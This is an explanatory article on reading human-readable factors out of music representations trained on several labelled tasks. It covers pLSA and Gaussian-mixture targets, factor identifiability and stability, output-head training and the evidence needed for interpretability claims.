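# Reading Human-Readable Factors Out of Representations Trained on Several Labelled Tasks

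## What is being claimed when a representation is called interpretable

A neural network turns an input, such as a sound recording, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. Shortly before the end, the input has become a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, from which the network computes its prediction. Researchers call this vector the network's representation of the input. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions come close to the labels in the training data, but nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers in the vector. Interpreting the representation means saying in human terms what it holds, for example that a certain combination of the numbers tracks genre, or that recordings from the 1970s lie together in one region. The hope that this is possible rests on the idea that different underlying factors explain the variation in the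 data, and that a good representation separates factors that are tangled in raw audio or raw pixels. This idea is central to *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012).

### One song, three sets of labels

Suppose listeners have tagged a funk single from 1976 "soul", "funk" and "disco", a catalogue gives its release year, and a lyrics site has its words, most of them about dancing. Real collections contain similar information. *The Million Song Dataset* (Bertin-Mahieux, Ellis and colleagues, 2011) describes a million popular tracks, with release years for about half of them and lyrics, only as word counts, for nearly a quarter. Any such set of labels can be used as a training task, and is then called a learning source.

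A network could train on the tags alone. In multi-task training it trains on several learning sources at once. The input is always the audio, and the tags, year and lyrics are the things to predict. The tasks share the early layers, and each learning source has its own output head: the last layer or layers, which turn the representation into a prediction for that source. Write $h$ for the shared layers and $c_t$ for the head of source $t$. The prediction for a song $x$ is then

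$$f_t(x) = c_t(h(x)).$$

Switching the task from tags to years changes the head $c_t$ but not the representation $h(x)$. *ATE-SG* (2023) describes this as several independent decodings of a single encoding. Some networks branch earlier, so each learning source also has its own part of the representation, called a representation block. The full representation is the concatenation of these blocks.

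*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic account of the approach and uses networks with one shared hidden layer. What the network learns for one task can help with the others, so adding labels to existing recordings can improve predictions. Sharing layers is still the most common form of multi-task learning, according to *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026). The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of unlocking a phone by face, which involves finding the face and identifying its owner at the same time.

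Raw tags are awkward targets because there are so many of them, some are typing errors or notes that listeners left for themselves, and many overlap. Songs tagged "funk", for example, are often tagged "soul" too. A latent factor is a hidden variable that summarises labels of this kind, and a statistical method infers it from which labels occur together. A few dozen factors can replace a huge vocabulary, and each song gets a factor distribution, a set of non-negative weights over the factors that sum to one. The 1976 single might have a weight of 0.7 on a soul-and-funk factor and 0.2 on a dance-pop factor, with the remaining 0.1 spread over the others. For release years, a factor covers a range of years instead of a group of words. The output heads learn to predict these weights, and each factor is named by its topic terms, the labels that weigh most in it.

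In *One Deep Music Representation to Rule Them All?*, Kim, Urbano and colleagues (2018) trained music networks on up to eight learning sources, including listeners' tags, release years and lyrics, with one output head per source. They mainly asked which sources and what degree of sharing produce a representation that suits many later tasks, but they also wanted one that people could interpret. For a network trained on five sources, they used the heads to predict factors for a collection of songs, plotted the songs in two dimensions, and printed the strongest topic terms over parts of the plot. They hoped that representations trained this way would eventually allow "semantic explainability", but they called the plot "early evidence" and said that considerable work remained on what the representations had learned.

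### What people want from a read-out

Caruana's 1997 work on multi-task training set aside the question of whether anyone could understand what the network had learned. One of his test problems, predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, later supplied one of the best-known arguments for why that question matters. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large medical project of the mid-1990s that chose logistic regression, a much simpler method, even though multi-task neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on a measure of how reliably a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive.

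A third kind of model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. But using the rule to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The networks had surely learned the same pattern, and the team knew several ways to correct it. They decided against using the networks because they worried about other patterns of the same sort, perhaps one about pregnant women, that nobody could see.

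Auditing means checking, before anyone depends on a model, whether it has learned something it should not have. Debugging means starting from a bad output and searching for its source. In a music service, the most common use would be explanation. A listener who is recommended a 1976 single might like to know why, and "because you play a lot of soul and funk" is a better answer than a list of numbers.

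A wrong read-out can do more harm than none, because people stop looking for the real explanation. The pneumonia team knew that they could not see inside the network, so they did not use it on patients. A plot showing the asthma patients as a tidy, correctly labelled group could easily have reassured them, even though it would not have shown whether asthma raised or lowered the risk score. The stakes are lower in music, but a listener who is told "soul and funk" when the recommendation really depended on tempo will adjust the wrong setting, and an engineer may spend a week cleaning tags that had no effect.

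Readable output also looks authoritative when it is wrong. AcousticBrainz, a public database of automatically generated music descriptions, lists the singer of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" as female with a probability of 78.5%, and the rhythm as a cha-cha-cha with a probability of 81.4%. Anyone who knows the record can see that both labels are wrong, but the same output for an unfamiliar song would look factual.

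### Five claims that a labelled plot can merge

Someone who sees a plot of songs labelled with sensible words may believe any or all of the following.

1. Prediction: the output heads predict the labels.
2. Readability: the factor can be read from the representation.
3. Naming: the topic terms describe the factor correctly.
4. Reliance: the model uses the factor to produce some other output.
5. Organisation: the factors account for the arrangement of the space as a whole.

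Each claim needs its own evidence. Prediction is the easiest to check. Researchers compare the heads' outputs with the labels of songs not used in training, then compare the resulting accuracy with that of a guess that ignores the audio. The second comparison matters because such a guess can do fairly well. Bertin-Mahieux and colleagues point out that many songs in the Million Song Dataset date from around 2007, so naming one fixed year for every song gives reasonable accuracy.

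The year head could beat that guess and place the single in the mid-1970s even if the release year cannot be read from the representation. Bertin-Mahieux and colleagues observe that a tag like "disco" usually belongs to songs of the 1970s, so a network that encoded only style would still date most such records correctly. But for a faithful imitation recorded in 2015, the year head would again predict 1976, because the representation contains no information about the date beyond what the style implies.

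The usual evidence for readability is a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b).$$

Researchers freeze the network, take its representation $h$, and fit only the weights $W$ and $b$ to predict the property of interest; $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. To separate year from style, they could fit and test the probe on funk records alone. They also need a control, because a probe can score well by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control from language research in which the probe must learn random labels attached to words. Its score on this task shows how much it can memorise. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, but a failed one is poor evidence that it is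 absent, since a different probe might have found it.

Readability is more closely related to prediction than the list suggests. A single-layer output head is nearly a linear probe, so when it predicts the soul-and-funk factor well, something correlated with that factor must be readable from the numbers it receives, though it is unclear what.

That doubt is strongest for the names given to factors. One factor that Kim and colleagues obtained from the tags has the topic terms "soul, rnb, funk, Neo-Soul". Most of these fit the 1976 single, but neo-soul is a style of the 1990s. Another factor has the terms "fun, catchy, happy, Favorite", and "Favorite" describes a listener's attachment more than anything in the recording. Better terms would not solve a second problem, which is that the terms come from statistics on the tags, whereas the network receives only the audio. It may predict the soul-and-funk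 factor from a heavy bass or from the sound of 1970s studio tape. The factor would then be readable, but its name would be wrong for what the network detects. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can locate, measure and even manipulate an internal property without knowing which human concept, if any, it corresponds to.

Evidence for a factor's name has to come from outside the tag statistics. Listeners could hear songs with high and low predicted weights on the factor, without seeing the weights, and sort them by the topic terms. If the terms are good, the sorting will match the weights. Even a good match is limited evidence, because a description can predict when an internal feature is active without confirming the feature's causal role, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

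Reliance is about that causal role, and it concerns an output other than the one trained to predict the factor. Kim and colleagues also used their representations in a recommender, a model that ranks songs for each listener. Let such a recommender offer the 1976 single to a soul enthusiast, and let the factor be both readable and well named. The recommender might still give that part of the representation almost no weight and rank the song by its tempo. Caruana had already described how this happens between tasks that share a layer: a task can keep its weights small on the hidden units it has no use for. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, turns the possibility into an exact construction. Take any representation $h$ and head $c$, append some extra information $q(x)$, and extend the head so that the addition has no effect:

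$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The predictions are unchanged, but a probe can now recover $q$ perfectly. Comparing predictions therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, although one holds the extra information and the other may not.

To test whether a model relies on a factor, researchers intervene on the representation. They delete or alter the factor, disturb the rest as little as they can, and measure how much the recommendations change. Observing that songs with a strong soul-and-funk factor go to soul enthusiasts is not enough, because a typical funk tempo could explain the pattern. Joshi and colleagues state a general rule from the study of causation, that evidence that two things go together does not justify a claim about what happens when someone changes one of them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) recommends asking both what information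 is present and what information the model uses, because neither can be inferred from the other.

Even if removing the factor changes who gets the single, the space as a whole may have some other arrangement. Soul-and-funk could be one direction among hundreds, while loudness accounts for most of the distance between songs. The single's nearest neighbours would then be records of every genre, mastered at about the same volume. To support the claim that the factors organise the space, researchers have to work in the full space and not only on the flat plot. They need to measure how much of the distance between songs the factors account for, and whether changing one factor leaves the parts of the representation tied to the others unchanged.

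That last test is hard to run on music. Work on separated representations commonly assumes, as *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains, that the factors behind the data tend to vary independently, but funk and the 1970s are not independent. If the tag head gives "funk" for a region of the plot and the year head gives the mid-1970s, both labels may refer to the same grouping.

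## Turning raw labels into factor distributions

Before training, researchers turn raw labels into targets for the output heads, and this step supplies every name that later appears on a labelled plot. Listeners' tags are hard to use directly, with one output per tag. The tag data that Kim and colleagues used contain 174,156 distinct tags, nearly four times the number of clips in their experiment (46,490), so a network would have very few examples of many tags. The tags are also noisy, and some are whole sentences. Other researchers had kept only the frequent tags, but this shrinks the sample because it excludes songs without one.

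Compressing each source's labels to the same number of factors also makes the training losses easier to compare. Without this, losses over 174,156 tags and over a few hundred expert genres can be on very different scales, so one source could dominate training for reasons unrelated to music.

### How probabilistic latent semantic analysis finds factors

For most of their sources, Kim and colleagues used probabilistic latent semantic analysis (pLSA), a method from text research. Hofmann (2013), in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis*, a paper that first appeared in 1999, developed it for documents and the words in them. In the music study, songs take the place of documents and tags take the place of words. The input is a table of counts $n(d,w)$, the number of times that song $d$ has tag $w$. The model is

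$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(w\mid k)\,p(k\mid d).$$

The left side is the probability that a tag drawn at random from song $d$ is $w$. Each factor $k$ has a distribution over the whole vocabulary, $p(w\mid k)$, which is the same for all songs. Each song has its own distribution over factors, $p(k\mid d)$. Given the factor, the tag does not depend on the song. Because a song can mix several factors, each factor needs to explain only some of the song's tags. A clustering method would put the whole song in one group, whose distribution would have to cover all of the song's tags.

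At the start, both sets of probabilities are unknown. An algorithm called expectation maximisation begins with random values and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates, for each tag of each song, how much of it to credit to each factor:

$$p(k\mid d,w)=\frac{p(w\mid k)\,p(k\mid d)}{\sum_{j}p(w\mid j)\,p(j\mid d)}.$$

The maximisation step treats these credits as counts and recalculates both sets of probabilities from them:

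$$p(w\mid k)\propto\sum_d n(d,w)\,p(k\mid d,w),\qquad p(k\mid d)\propto\sum_w n(d,w)\,p(k\mid d,w).$$

In an example with only two factors, the funk single from 1976 has the tags "soul", "funk" and "disco" once each. A soul-and-funk factor currently gives these tags probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A dance-pop factor gives them 0.1, 0 and 0.5, with the remaining 0.4 on other tags. The single starts with a weight of 0.5 on each factor. The expectation step then credits the soul-and-funk factor with 0.8 of "soul", all of "funk" and 0.29 of "disco". The single's new weight on that factor is the average of the three, 0.70, and its weight on dance-pop is 0.30. The step that updates these weights also updates the factors' tag probabilities, using the credits from all songs. The cycle repeats until the values stop changing much.

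They settle at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves, so a different random start can lead to different factors. The model also has many parameters. *PLSA* needs $KN+KM$ of them for $N$ documents, $M$ words and $K$ factors, according to *Assessing Wikipedia-Based Cross-Language Retrieval Models* (2014). With 46,490 clips, 174,156 tags and 50 factors, that is about 11 million, and each extra clip adds 50. To limit overfitting, Hofmann raised the terms in the expectation step to a power below one, which evens out the credits, and kept lowering the power as long as predictions on held-out data improved.

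The result is two tables, $p(w\mid k)$, which supplies the topic terms, and $p(k\mid d)$, which supplies the targets for the output head. A word can rank high in several factors, with a different meaning in each. When Hofmann fitted 128 factors to 1,568 research abstracts on clustering, "segment" was prominent in one factor about images and in another about speech. In an abstract on medical imaging, the model assigned the word to the image factor with probability 0.951. The tag "hardcore" could also rank high in two factors, since it can mean a kind of punk or a kind of techno, and only the other terms in each factor would show which meaning applies.

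### Bell curves for years and tempos

A release year is a single number, so there are no co-occurring labels to analyse. For years and tempos, Kim and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture, which describes how the values are spread over the whole collection as a sum of bell curves. Curve $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a width $\sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the collection. A song with value $v$ gets the weights

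$$z_k(v)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(v;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(v;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of the bell curve at $v$. With two curves of equal share, centred on 1974 and 1982 and each with a standard deviation of four years, the 1976 single gets weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

If the catalogue is wrong by a year, these weights shift only a little. The typical error in tempo data is much larger, because software often reports half or double the true tempo. A song that runs at 120 beats per minute but is listed at 60 will get nearly all its weight on the wrong curves, and the mixture doesn't correct this. The conversion also discards order, because the network receives the curves as separate categories, with no indication that 1974 is closer to 1982 than to 2005.

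### The targets in the music study

Kim and colleagues prepared eight learning sources:

| Learning source | Raw size | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners' tags | 174,156 | pLSA |
| Tags pooled by artist | 522,366 | pLSA |
| Listening profiles | 949,813 | pLSA |
| Expert genres from a Dutch music library | 367 | pLSA |
| Lyrics | 5,000 | Down-weighting of common words, then pLSA |
| Release year | One number | Gaussian mixture |
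| Tempo | One number | Gaussian mixture |
| Whether two clips come from the same track | Yes or no | None |

They used 50 factors for each pLSA source and 50 bell curves each for years and tempos. They kept the number the same so that they could compare sources fairly, rather than choosing the number that best describes each source.

Two of the five example tag factors, the soul factor and a metal factor ("Melodic Death Metal, black metal, doom metal, Gothic Metal"), are plain lists of styles. The factor "indie rock, indie, british, Scottish" mixes style with nationality, "pop, pop rock, dance, male vocalists" mixes style with the singer's voice, and "fun, catchy, happy, Favorite" mixes mood with approval. A method that uses only co-occurrence can be expected to produce such mixtures. If people who enjoy a cheerful song tend to tag it both "happy" and "Favorite", one factor can account for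 both tags. A mournful song that many listeners love may then also get some weight on this factor, because the method has to assign its "Favorite" tags to some factor, so the weight alone doesn't show whether a song is cheerful or well liked.

Some factors have no readable terms. In the listening profiles, the "vocabulary" presumably consists of listeners, so a factor's strongest entries would be account numbers.

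### Factors from artists and from joined tag sets

Kim, Won and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem in *Transfer Learning of Artist Group Factors to Musical Genre Classification*. They distrusted the genre labels in their dataset, partly because uploaders had usually labelled whole albums, even when the tracks differed in genre. The artist's name is a more objective label, but there are thousands of artists with only a few tracks each, so they sorted the artists into groups. They described each artist in four ways: by timbre, by changes in timbre, by 4,374 features that software computes for each song, and by 150 genre and subgenre labels. For the three audio descriptions, they sorted the measurements into 2,048 clusters and counted how often each cluster occurred in the artist's music. They reduced each description to 40 groups, which they called artist group factors. Only the groups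 based on genre labels come with words, because the strongest "terms" of a timbre group are cluster numbers. A timbre group can still serve as a training target just as well.

To form the groups, they used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which has the same mixture formula as pLSA but adds an assumption about how the weights vary between documents. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the process that LDA assumes. The process first draws each document's topic weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw such weights at random. For each word, it then draws a topic according to those weights and draws the word from that topic. Fitting LDA means inferring the topics and weights from the words. With a small Dirichlet parameter, most documents concentrate on one or two topics, whereas pLSA makes no assumption about how the weights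 are distributed.

Another choice is whether to keep the learning sources separate. The music study has separate factors for tags, years and lyrics. Schindler and Knees (2019), in *Multi-Task Music Representation Learning from Multi-Label Embeddings*, joined four sets of expert tags (genres, styles, moods and themes) for 143,587 tracks before looking for factors. One factor connects the theme "girls night out", the style "dance pop", the mood "sexy" and the genre "r&b". Joining the sets can reveal a pattern that runs across them, but it makes it harder to tell which kind of label a prediction is based on.

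Schindler and Knees used latent semantic indexing, an older method that splits the table of tags and tracks into directions with positive and negative values. One direction from styles and moods runs from "intimate" and "gentle" to "aggressive" and "angry", which is easy to interpret. But the negative end of the "girls night out" factor contains both sophisticated jazz and religious music, which have little in common except that they differ from dance pop. The values are not factor distributions, since they can be negative and need not sum to one. Schindler and Knees used them to decide which tracks the network should place close together and which far apart.

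### Different factors can fit the same tags

Even with clean tags and unlimited data, pLSA may have no single right answer. Take a vocabulary of three tags, "soul", "dance" and "electronic", in that order, and two factors:

$$A=(0.8,\,0.2,\,0),\qquad B=(0,\,0.2,\,0.8).$$

Suppose every track in the collection has between 25% and 75% of $A$ and the rest of $B$. A track with weight $a$ on $A$ then has the tag probabilities $(0.8a,\ 0.2,\ 0.8-0.8a)$. Now replace the factors with

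$$A'=(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2),\qquad B'=(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.6),$$

and give each track the weight $a'=2a-0.5$ on $A'$. The probability of "soul" is $0.2+0.4a'=0.8a$, exactly as before, and the other two tags match as well.

| Weight on $A$ | Weight on $A'$ | Probabilities of "soul", "dance", "electronic" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

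Both pairs assign the same probability to every possible set of tags, so collecting more tags of the same kind would never distinguish them. But they describe the music differently, because a track with weight 0.75 on $A$ is three-quarters soul in one description and pure soul in the other. The topic terms also differ, since "electronic" is absent from $A$ but ties with "dance" for second place in $A'$. Every pair of factors between these two pairs, such as $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$, fits equally well.

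Chen, He and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Topic Models* that a topic model without further constraints is "almost always non-identifiable". In their geometric explanation, each song is a point in the space of tag distributions, the factors are the corners of a shape that encloses all the points, and more than one such shape usually exists.

An extra assumption can settle which factors are correct, provided the assumption is true. Researchers may assume that every factor has an anchor word, which occurs in no other factor. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives the examples of "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. In the three-tag example, this assumption selects $A$ and $B$, because "soul" then occurs only in $A$ and "electronic" only in $B$. Researchers may instead assume that every factor has at least one pure song. If the collection includes tracks at both 25% and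 75%, those tracks count as the pure songs, and this assumption selects $A'$ and $B'$. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and researchers cannot tell from the tags which is true.

Chen and colleagues point out that real topics often share their keywords, so anchor words may not exist. They prove that a weaker condition is enough if the researcher chooses the smallest enclosing shape: the songs must be sufficiently spread out over the possible mixtures. LDA with a uniform distribution of weights is biased towards small shapes, so it would tend to produce $A'$ and $B'$ here. Other distributions of weights create other biases. Plain pLSA has no such bias, so which of the equally good answers it produces can depend on its starting values.

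### Choosing the number and testing stability

Too few factors merge things that belong apart, and too many split the data arbitrarily. Several formulas claim to find the right number. Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*, tested them on artificial texts with a known number of topics. They modelled the texts on economics articles (38 topics), conference abstracts (12) and technology news (70), and recorded the average number that each criterion selected:

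| Criterion | 38 topics | 12 topics | 70 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular Bayesian information criterion | 40.2 | 12.3 | 65.4 |
| Lowest similarity between topics | 53.4 | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Highest coherence of top words | 47.9 | 2.0 | 79.5 |
| Best fit to word frequencies | 55.8 | 31.7 | 88.0 |

The singular Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, came closest each time. The criterion based on fit alone nearly always selected a number close to the largest available. Coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur in the same documents, reduced 12 topics to two.

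Researchers can also test stability by repeating the analysis and checking whether the same factors return. Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, fit a reference model to the full collection and further models to random subsamples, then pair each subsample model's factors with the reference model's so that their top terms agree as closely as possible. They repeat this for each candidate number of factors and look for peaks in the average agreement.

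Greene and colleagues compare lists of terms with a score that gives more weight to terms near the top. At each depth, the score is the number of shared terms divided by the number of distinct terms across both lists, and these values are then averaged. For "soul, funk, disco" and "funk, soul, rnb", the first terms differ, so depth one scores 0. The first two terms are the same apart from their order, so depth two scores 1. At depth three, the lists share two of four distinct terms, which scores 0.5. The average is 0.5. Stability can peak at more than one number of topics. On one set of newspaper articles with six official categories, Greene and colleagues found another peak at three topics. Sometimes stability is high across a broad range. In *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), it stayed high even above 25 topics, and the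 researchers settled on 20.

It is unclear whether larger models are more or less stable. In *A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020), which compared models with 20 to 500 topics, larger models were less stable. But in *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), the random seed, which sets the starting values, mattered most with five topics and least with 200. The two studies measured stability differently, so a music study would have to test stability on its own labels.

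A single average can also hide a few bad factors. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) scores each topic separately against models from five other seeds and lets one topic match several, so a topic that splits in two does not count as lost. A similar test could show that the soul factor appears every time while "fun, catchy, happy, Favorite" appears only once. The test should compare the songs' weights as well as the terms, because the network learns the weights. In the three-tag example, "soul" leads both $A$ and $A'$, but a track's weight can fall from 0.25 to zero between them.

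Factors could pass the test and still be wrong. Magsarjav and colleagues generated 50 collections of artificial documents from ten known topics and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times. In most cases, the topics from different runs resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. When the true topics shared no words, LDA recovered their top ten terms but estimated the full word probabilities less accurately. Music tags overlap heavily, so a soul factor that appears in every run may still include or leave out the wrong tags.

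### Topic models with language models

Newer methods use large language models to find topics. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) prompts a language model to write topics as short labels with descriptions, which are easier to read than lists of terms. On Wikipedia articles, its topics matched human categories better than the strongest competing method's did (0.74 against 0.64 on a purity measure). But it only marks each topic as present or absent in a document, so it provides no weights for an output head to learn.

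Li, Abaskohi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, keep the weights. They ask a small language model for a one-word theme for each document and record the probability it gives to each of 2,000 vocabulary words as the next word. An ordinary topic model then learns to reproduce these probabilities. A post about a hockey trade can get weight on "hockey" even if it never uses the word. In tests on three text collections, this method grouped documents by their true categories better than all the older methods they tried. For a song whose only tag is "funk", a similar method might add some weight on "soul". That would help with sparse tags, but the added weight would come from what the language model has learned about the two words, so it might not match how the song sounds.

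The number of topics is also still a problem. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, ran TopicGPT on summaries of US bills and got 73 topics. The same procedure with two other language models produced 118 and 317. The original version produced only four topics on a set of science fiction summaries. In their study with 120 participants, language-model topics were more readable than LDA's, but on specialised material they were often too general to teach people much about the documents.

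Repeated runs are still necessary, and *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) recommends comparing their topics by similarity, since coherence scores need word lists. Methods that cluster documents also vary between runs. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard versions often score only about 0.72 for agreement between runs, where 1 means identical groupings. In *Semantic-Augmented Latent Topic Modeling with LLM-in-the-Loop*, Hong, Zhang and Jiang (2025) used a language model to choose starting values for LDA, an older method. This helped in the early rounds but led to the worst final result. Using the model to correct the finished topics raised coherence by 5.86%.

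### What 50 factors cannot express

A pLSA target with 50 factors has 49 free numbers, since the weights sum to one. Two songs with the same weights get the same predicted probability for each of the 174,156 tags. If northern soul and neo-soul share a factor and no other factor separates them, the target doesn't distinguish them, and back-mapping cannot recover the difference. The amount of detail lost depends on the label source, since 50 factors provide one for every seven expert genres but only one for every 3,500 listener tags.

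Detailed tags may need more than 50 factors. Schindler and Knees tried up to 400 and checked how often a track's 100 nearest neighbours shared its style. With all four tag sets joined, precision was 0.0173 with 340 factors and 0.0117 with 20. For the 21 broad genres, three factors were enough to retrieve tracks of the same genre. Their factors came from a different method, so these results do not transfer directly to pLSA, but they suggest that the same number of factors may not suit every source.

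Requiring the weights to sum to one also limits what a target can represent. A song that is strongly soul and strongly dance has to divide its weight between the two, so it may get a lower soul weight than a song with fewer strong factors. The weights also do not show how much evidence they are based on: a song with two tags can have the same distribution as a song with two hundred. A soul weight near zero may mean that listeners heard no soul in the song, or only that nobody thought to add the tag.

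## Training one output head per source and reading it back as labels

Each song now has a target for every learning source, which the network has to predict from the audio. Kim and colleagues cut a random 2.5-second excerpt from a 30-second preview and turn each stereo channel into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's loudness in 128 frequency bands at 216 successive moments.

Seven convolutional layers process the grids. Each slides small filters over its input and records how well each patch matches each filter. Early filters can pick out simple shapes, such as the sharp onset of a drum, and later ones combine these into larger patterns. The network then averages the output of each of the last layer's 256 filters over the whole excerpt. Another layer, called the feature layer, converts these averages into 256 new numbers, which are the representation $h(x)$.

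The output head is a single layer on top. It computes a score $a_k$ for each factor $k$, which is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into a distribution:

$$a_k = w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k,\qquad \hat z_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

With 50 factors, a head has 12,850 parameters. The source whose labels only indicate whether two excerpts come from the same track has a different head, which compares their representations and outputs yes or no.

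### The loss and its gradient

Training needs a measure of how far the prediction $\hat z$ is from the target $z$. The music study uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

$$\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,\hat z)=\sum_k z_k\log\frac{z_k}{\hat z_k}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Only the part $-\sum_k z_k\log\hat z_k$ depends on the network, and *Deep Label Distribution Learning with Label Ambiguity* (2016) uses exactly this part to train a softmax layer on label distributions. Its derivative with respect to a score is very simple:

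$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial a_k}=\hat z_k-z_k.$$

The gradient for each factor is the prediction minus the target. If the 1976 single has targets of 0.7 on soul-and-funk, 0.2 on dance-pop and 0.1 on a third factor, and the head predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the soul-and-funk score and lowers the other two. It also multiplies these differences by the head's weights and passes the result back through the representation to update the layers that produce it.

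At each step, the training program picks one learning source at random, draws 128 songs with their targets for that source, and updates the layers that the source uses. A step on tags changes every layer that tags and years share, but not the year head. Kim and colleagues lengthen the training in proportion to the number of sources, so each source gets about as many steps as it would in a network of its own.

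### From separate networks to full sharing

The designs differ in where the network splits into a branch for each source.

| Design | Layers that all sources share | Length of the representation with five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, joined afterwards | None | 1,280 |
| Branching at the second, fourth or sixth convolutional stage | Those before the branch | 1,280 |
| Full sharing | All except the heads | 256 |

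Kim and colleagues compared these five multi-source designs with networks trained on one source. They trained 425 networks in about five weeks: 48 on a single source, 25 on all eight sources, and 352 of the 1,230 other possible combinations of design and sources. A program chose the 352 one at a time to keep the designs and sources as balanced as possible. They then froze each network and trained small models on its representation for seven target datasets: three for genre, one for instruments, two for the emotional intensity and positivity of music, and one for recommendation.

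Standardising the scores within each dataset allowed them to be combined. In the best designs, each additional source raised performance by about 0.16 standard deviations, so going from two sources to eight raised it by nearly one standard deviation. In the fully shared design, the number of sources had no statistically clear effect. Separate networks did best, although their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of networks that branched at the second stage. Full sharing beat only the single-source networks.

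More sharing went with worse transfer, but sharing may not be the cause. With eight sources, the joined representations have 2,048 numbers, while the fully shared one still has 256. Most of the network's weights are in its last layers, so even late branching makes the network about 6.3 times as large as a single-source one, compared with 1.2 times for full sharing. With representations of equal length, the fully shared network generally beat the single-source networks on every dataset except the one on instruments. A fully shared network with a 2,048-unit feature layer would have been a better test of whether sharing itself hurts transfer.

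Other music studies are inconclusive. In their work on artist groups, Kim and colleagues trained on 31 combinations of five tasks, using both separate networks and networks that shared their first convolutional block. With all five tasks, sharing gave a slightly better log loss (0.773 against 0.789; lower is better) but a slightly worse F1 score (0.657 against 0.660). They also trained a wider network on genre alone, with as many weights as the multi-task networks. The shared five-task network had a better log loss than this one, so the extra tasks seem to help beyond the effect of network size, but the F1 results were less favourable.

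*Music Representation Learning Based on Editorial Metadata from Discogs* (Alonso-Jiménez, Serra and Bogdanov, 2022) trained networks on 3.3 million tracks to recognise excerpts from the same track, release, artist or record label. Joining the four representations into one of 5,120 numbers beat the best single representation on only one of six test datasets. A network trained on all four relations together did not beat the best single one on any of the six. Longer representations and more sources therefore do not guarantee better transfer. The four relations all come from one catalogue, so they may overlap more than tags, tempos and lyrics do.

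### Which source a block belongs to

The designs also differ in how easy the representation is to interpret. With separate networks, only the tags train the tag block, so researchers know which labels shaped it. With branching, this is true only of the layers above the branch, because every source affects the layers below it. The plotted network in the music study branches this way, with one block for each of five sources.

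In a fully shared vector, no group of numbers is reserved for one source. For example, in a representation of two numbers, the score for soul might be $2h_1+h_2$ and the score for the 1970s $h_1+2h_2$. Both heads use both numbers, so neither number is "the tag part". This overlap can be unavoidable. A softmax head's output depends only on differences between scores, so a head with 50 factors reads at most 49 independent directions. Six such heads could read 294 directions in total, but the representation has only 256, so if every head uses all its directions, the heads can't all read separate ones.

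Heads on a shared body can also influence one another. *What's in your Head?* (2021) put several heads on one language model and found that training one head could steer a second head's output beyond what the second was trained to do. The steered head's output often explained the model's predictions. This could help with interpretation, but it also means that a tag head's output in a fully shared music network may partly reflect what the network learned from years or lyrics.

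Even with separate networks, a block named after the source whose labels trained it may contain much else. The tag block, for instance, can also hold information about the release date, and the transfer results suggest that such overlap is common. When Kim and colleagues left out the source that worked best alone for a target dataset, the remaining sources usually made up for it. The exception was a collection of ballroom dances, where the tempo source accounted for 96% of the variation that they could attribute to the choice of sources.

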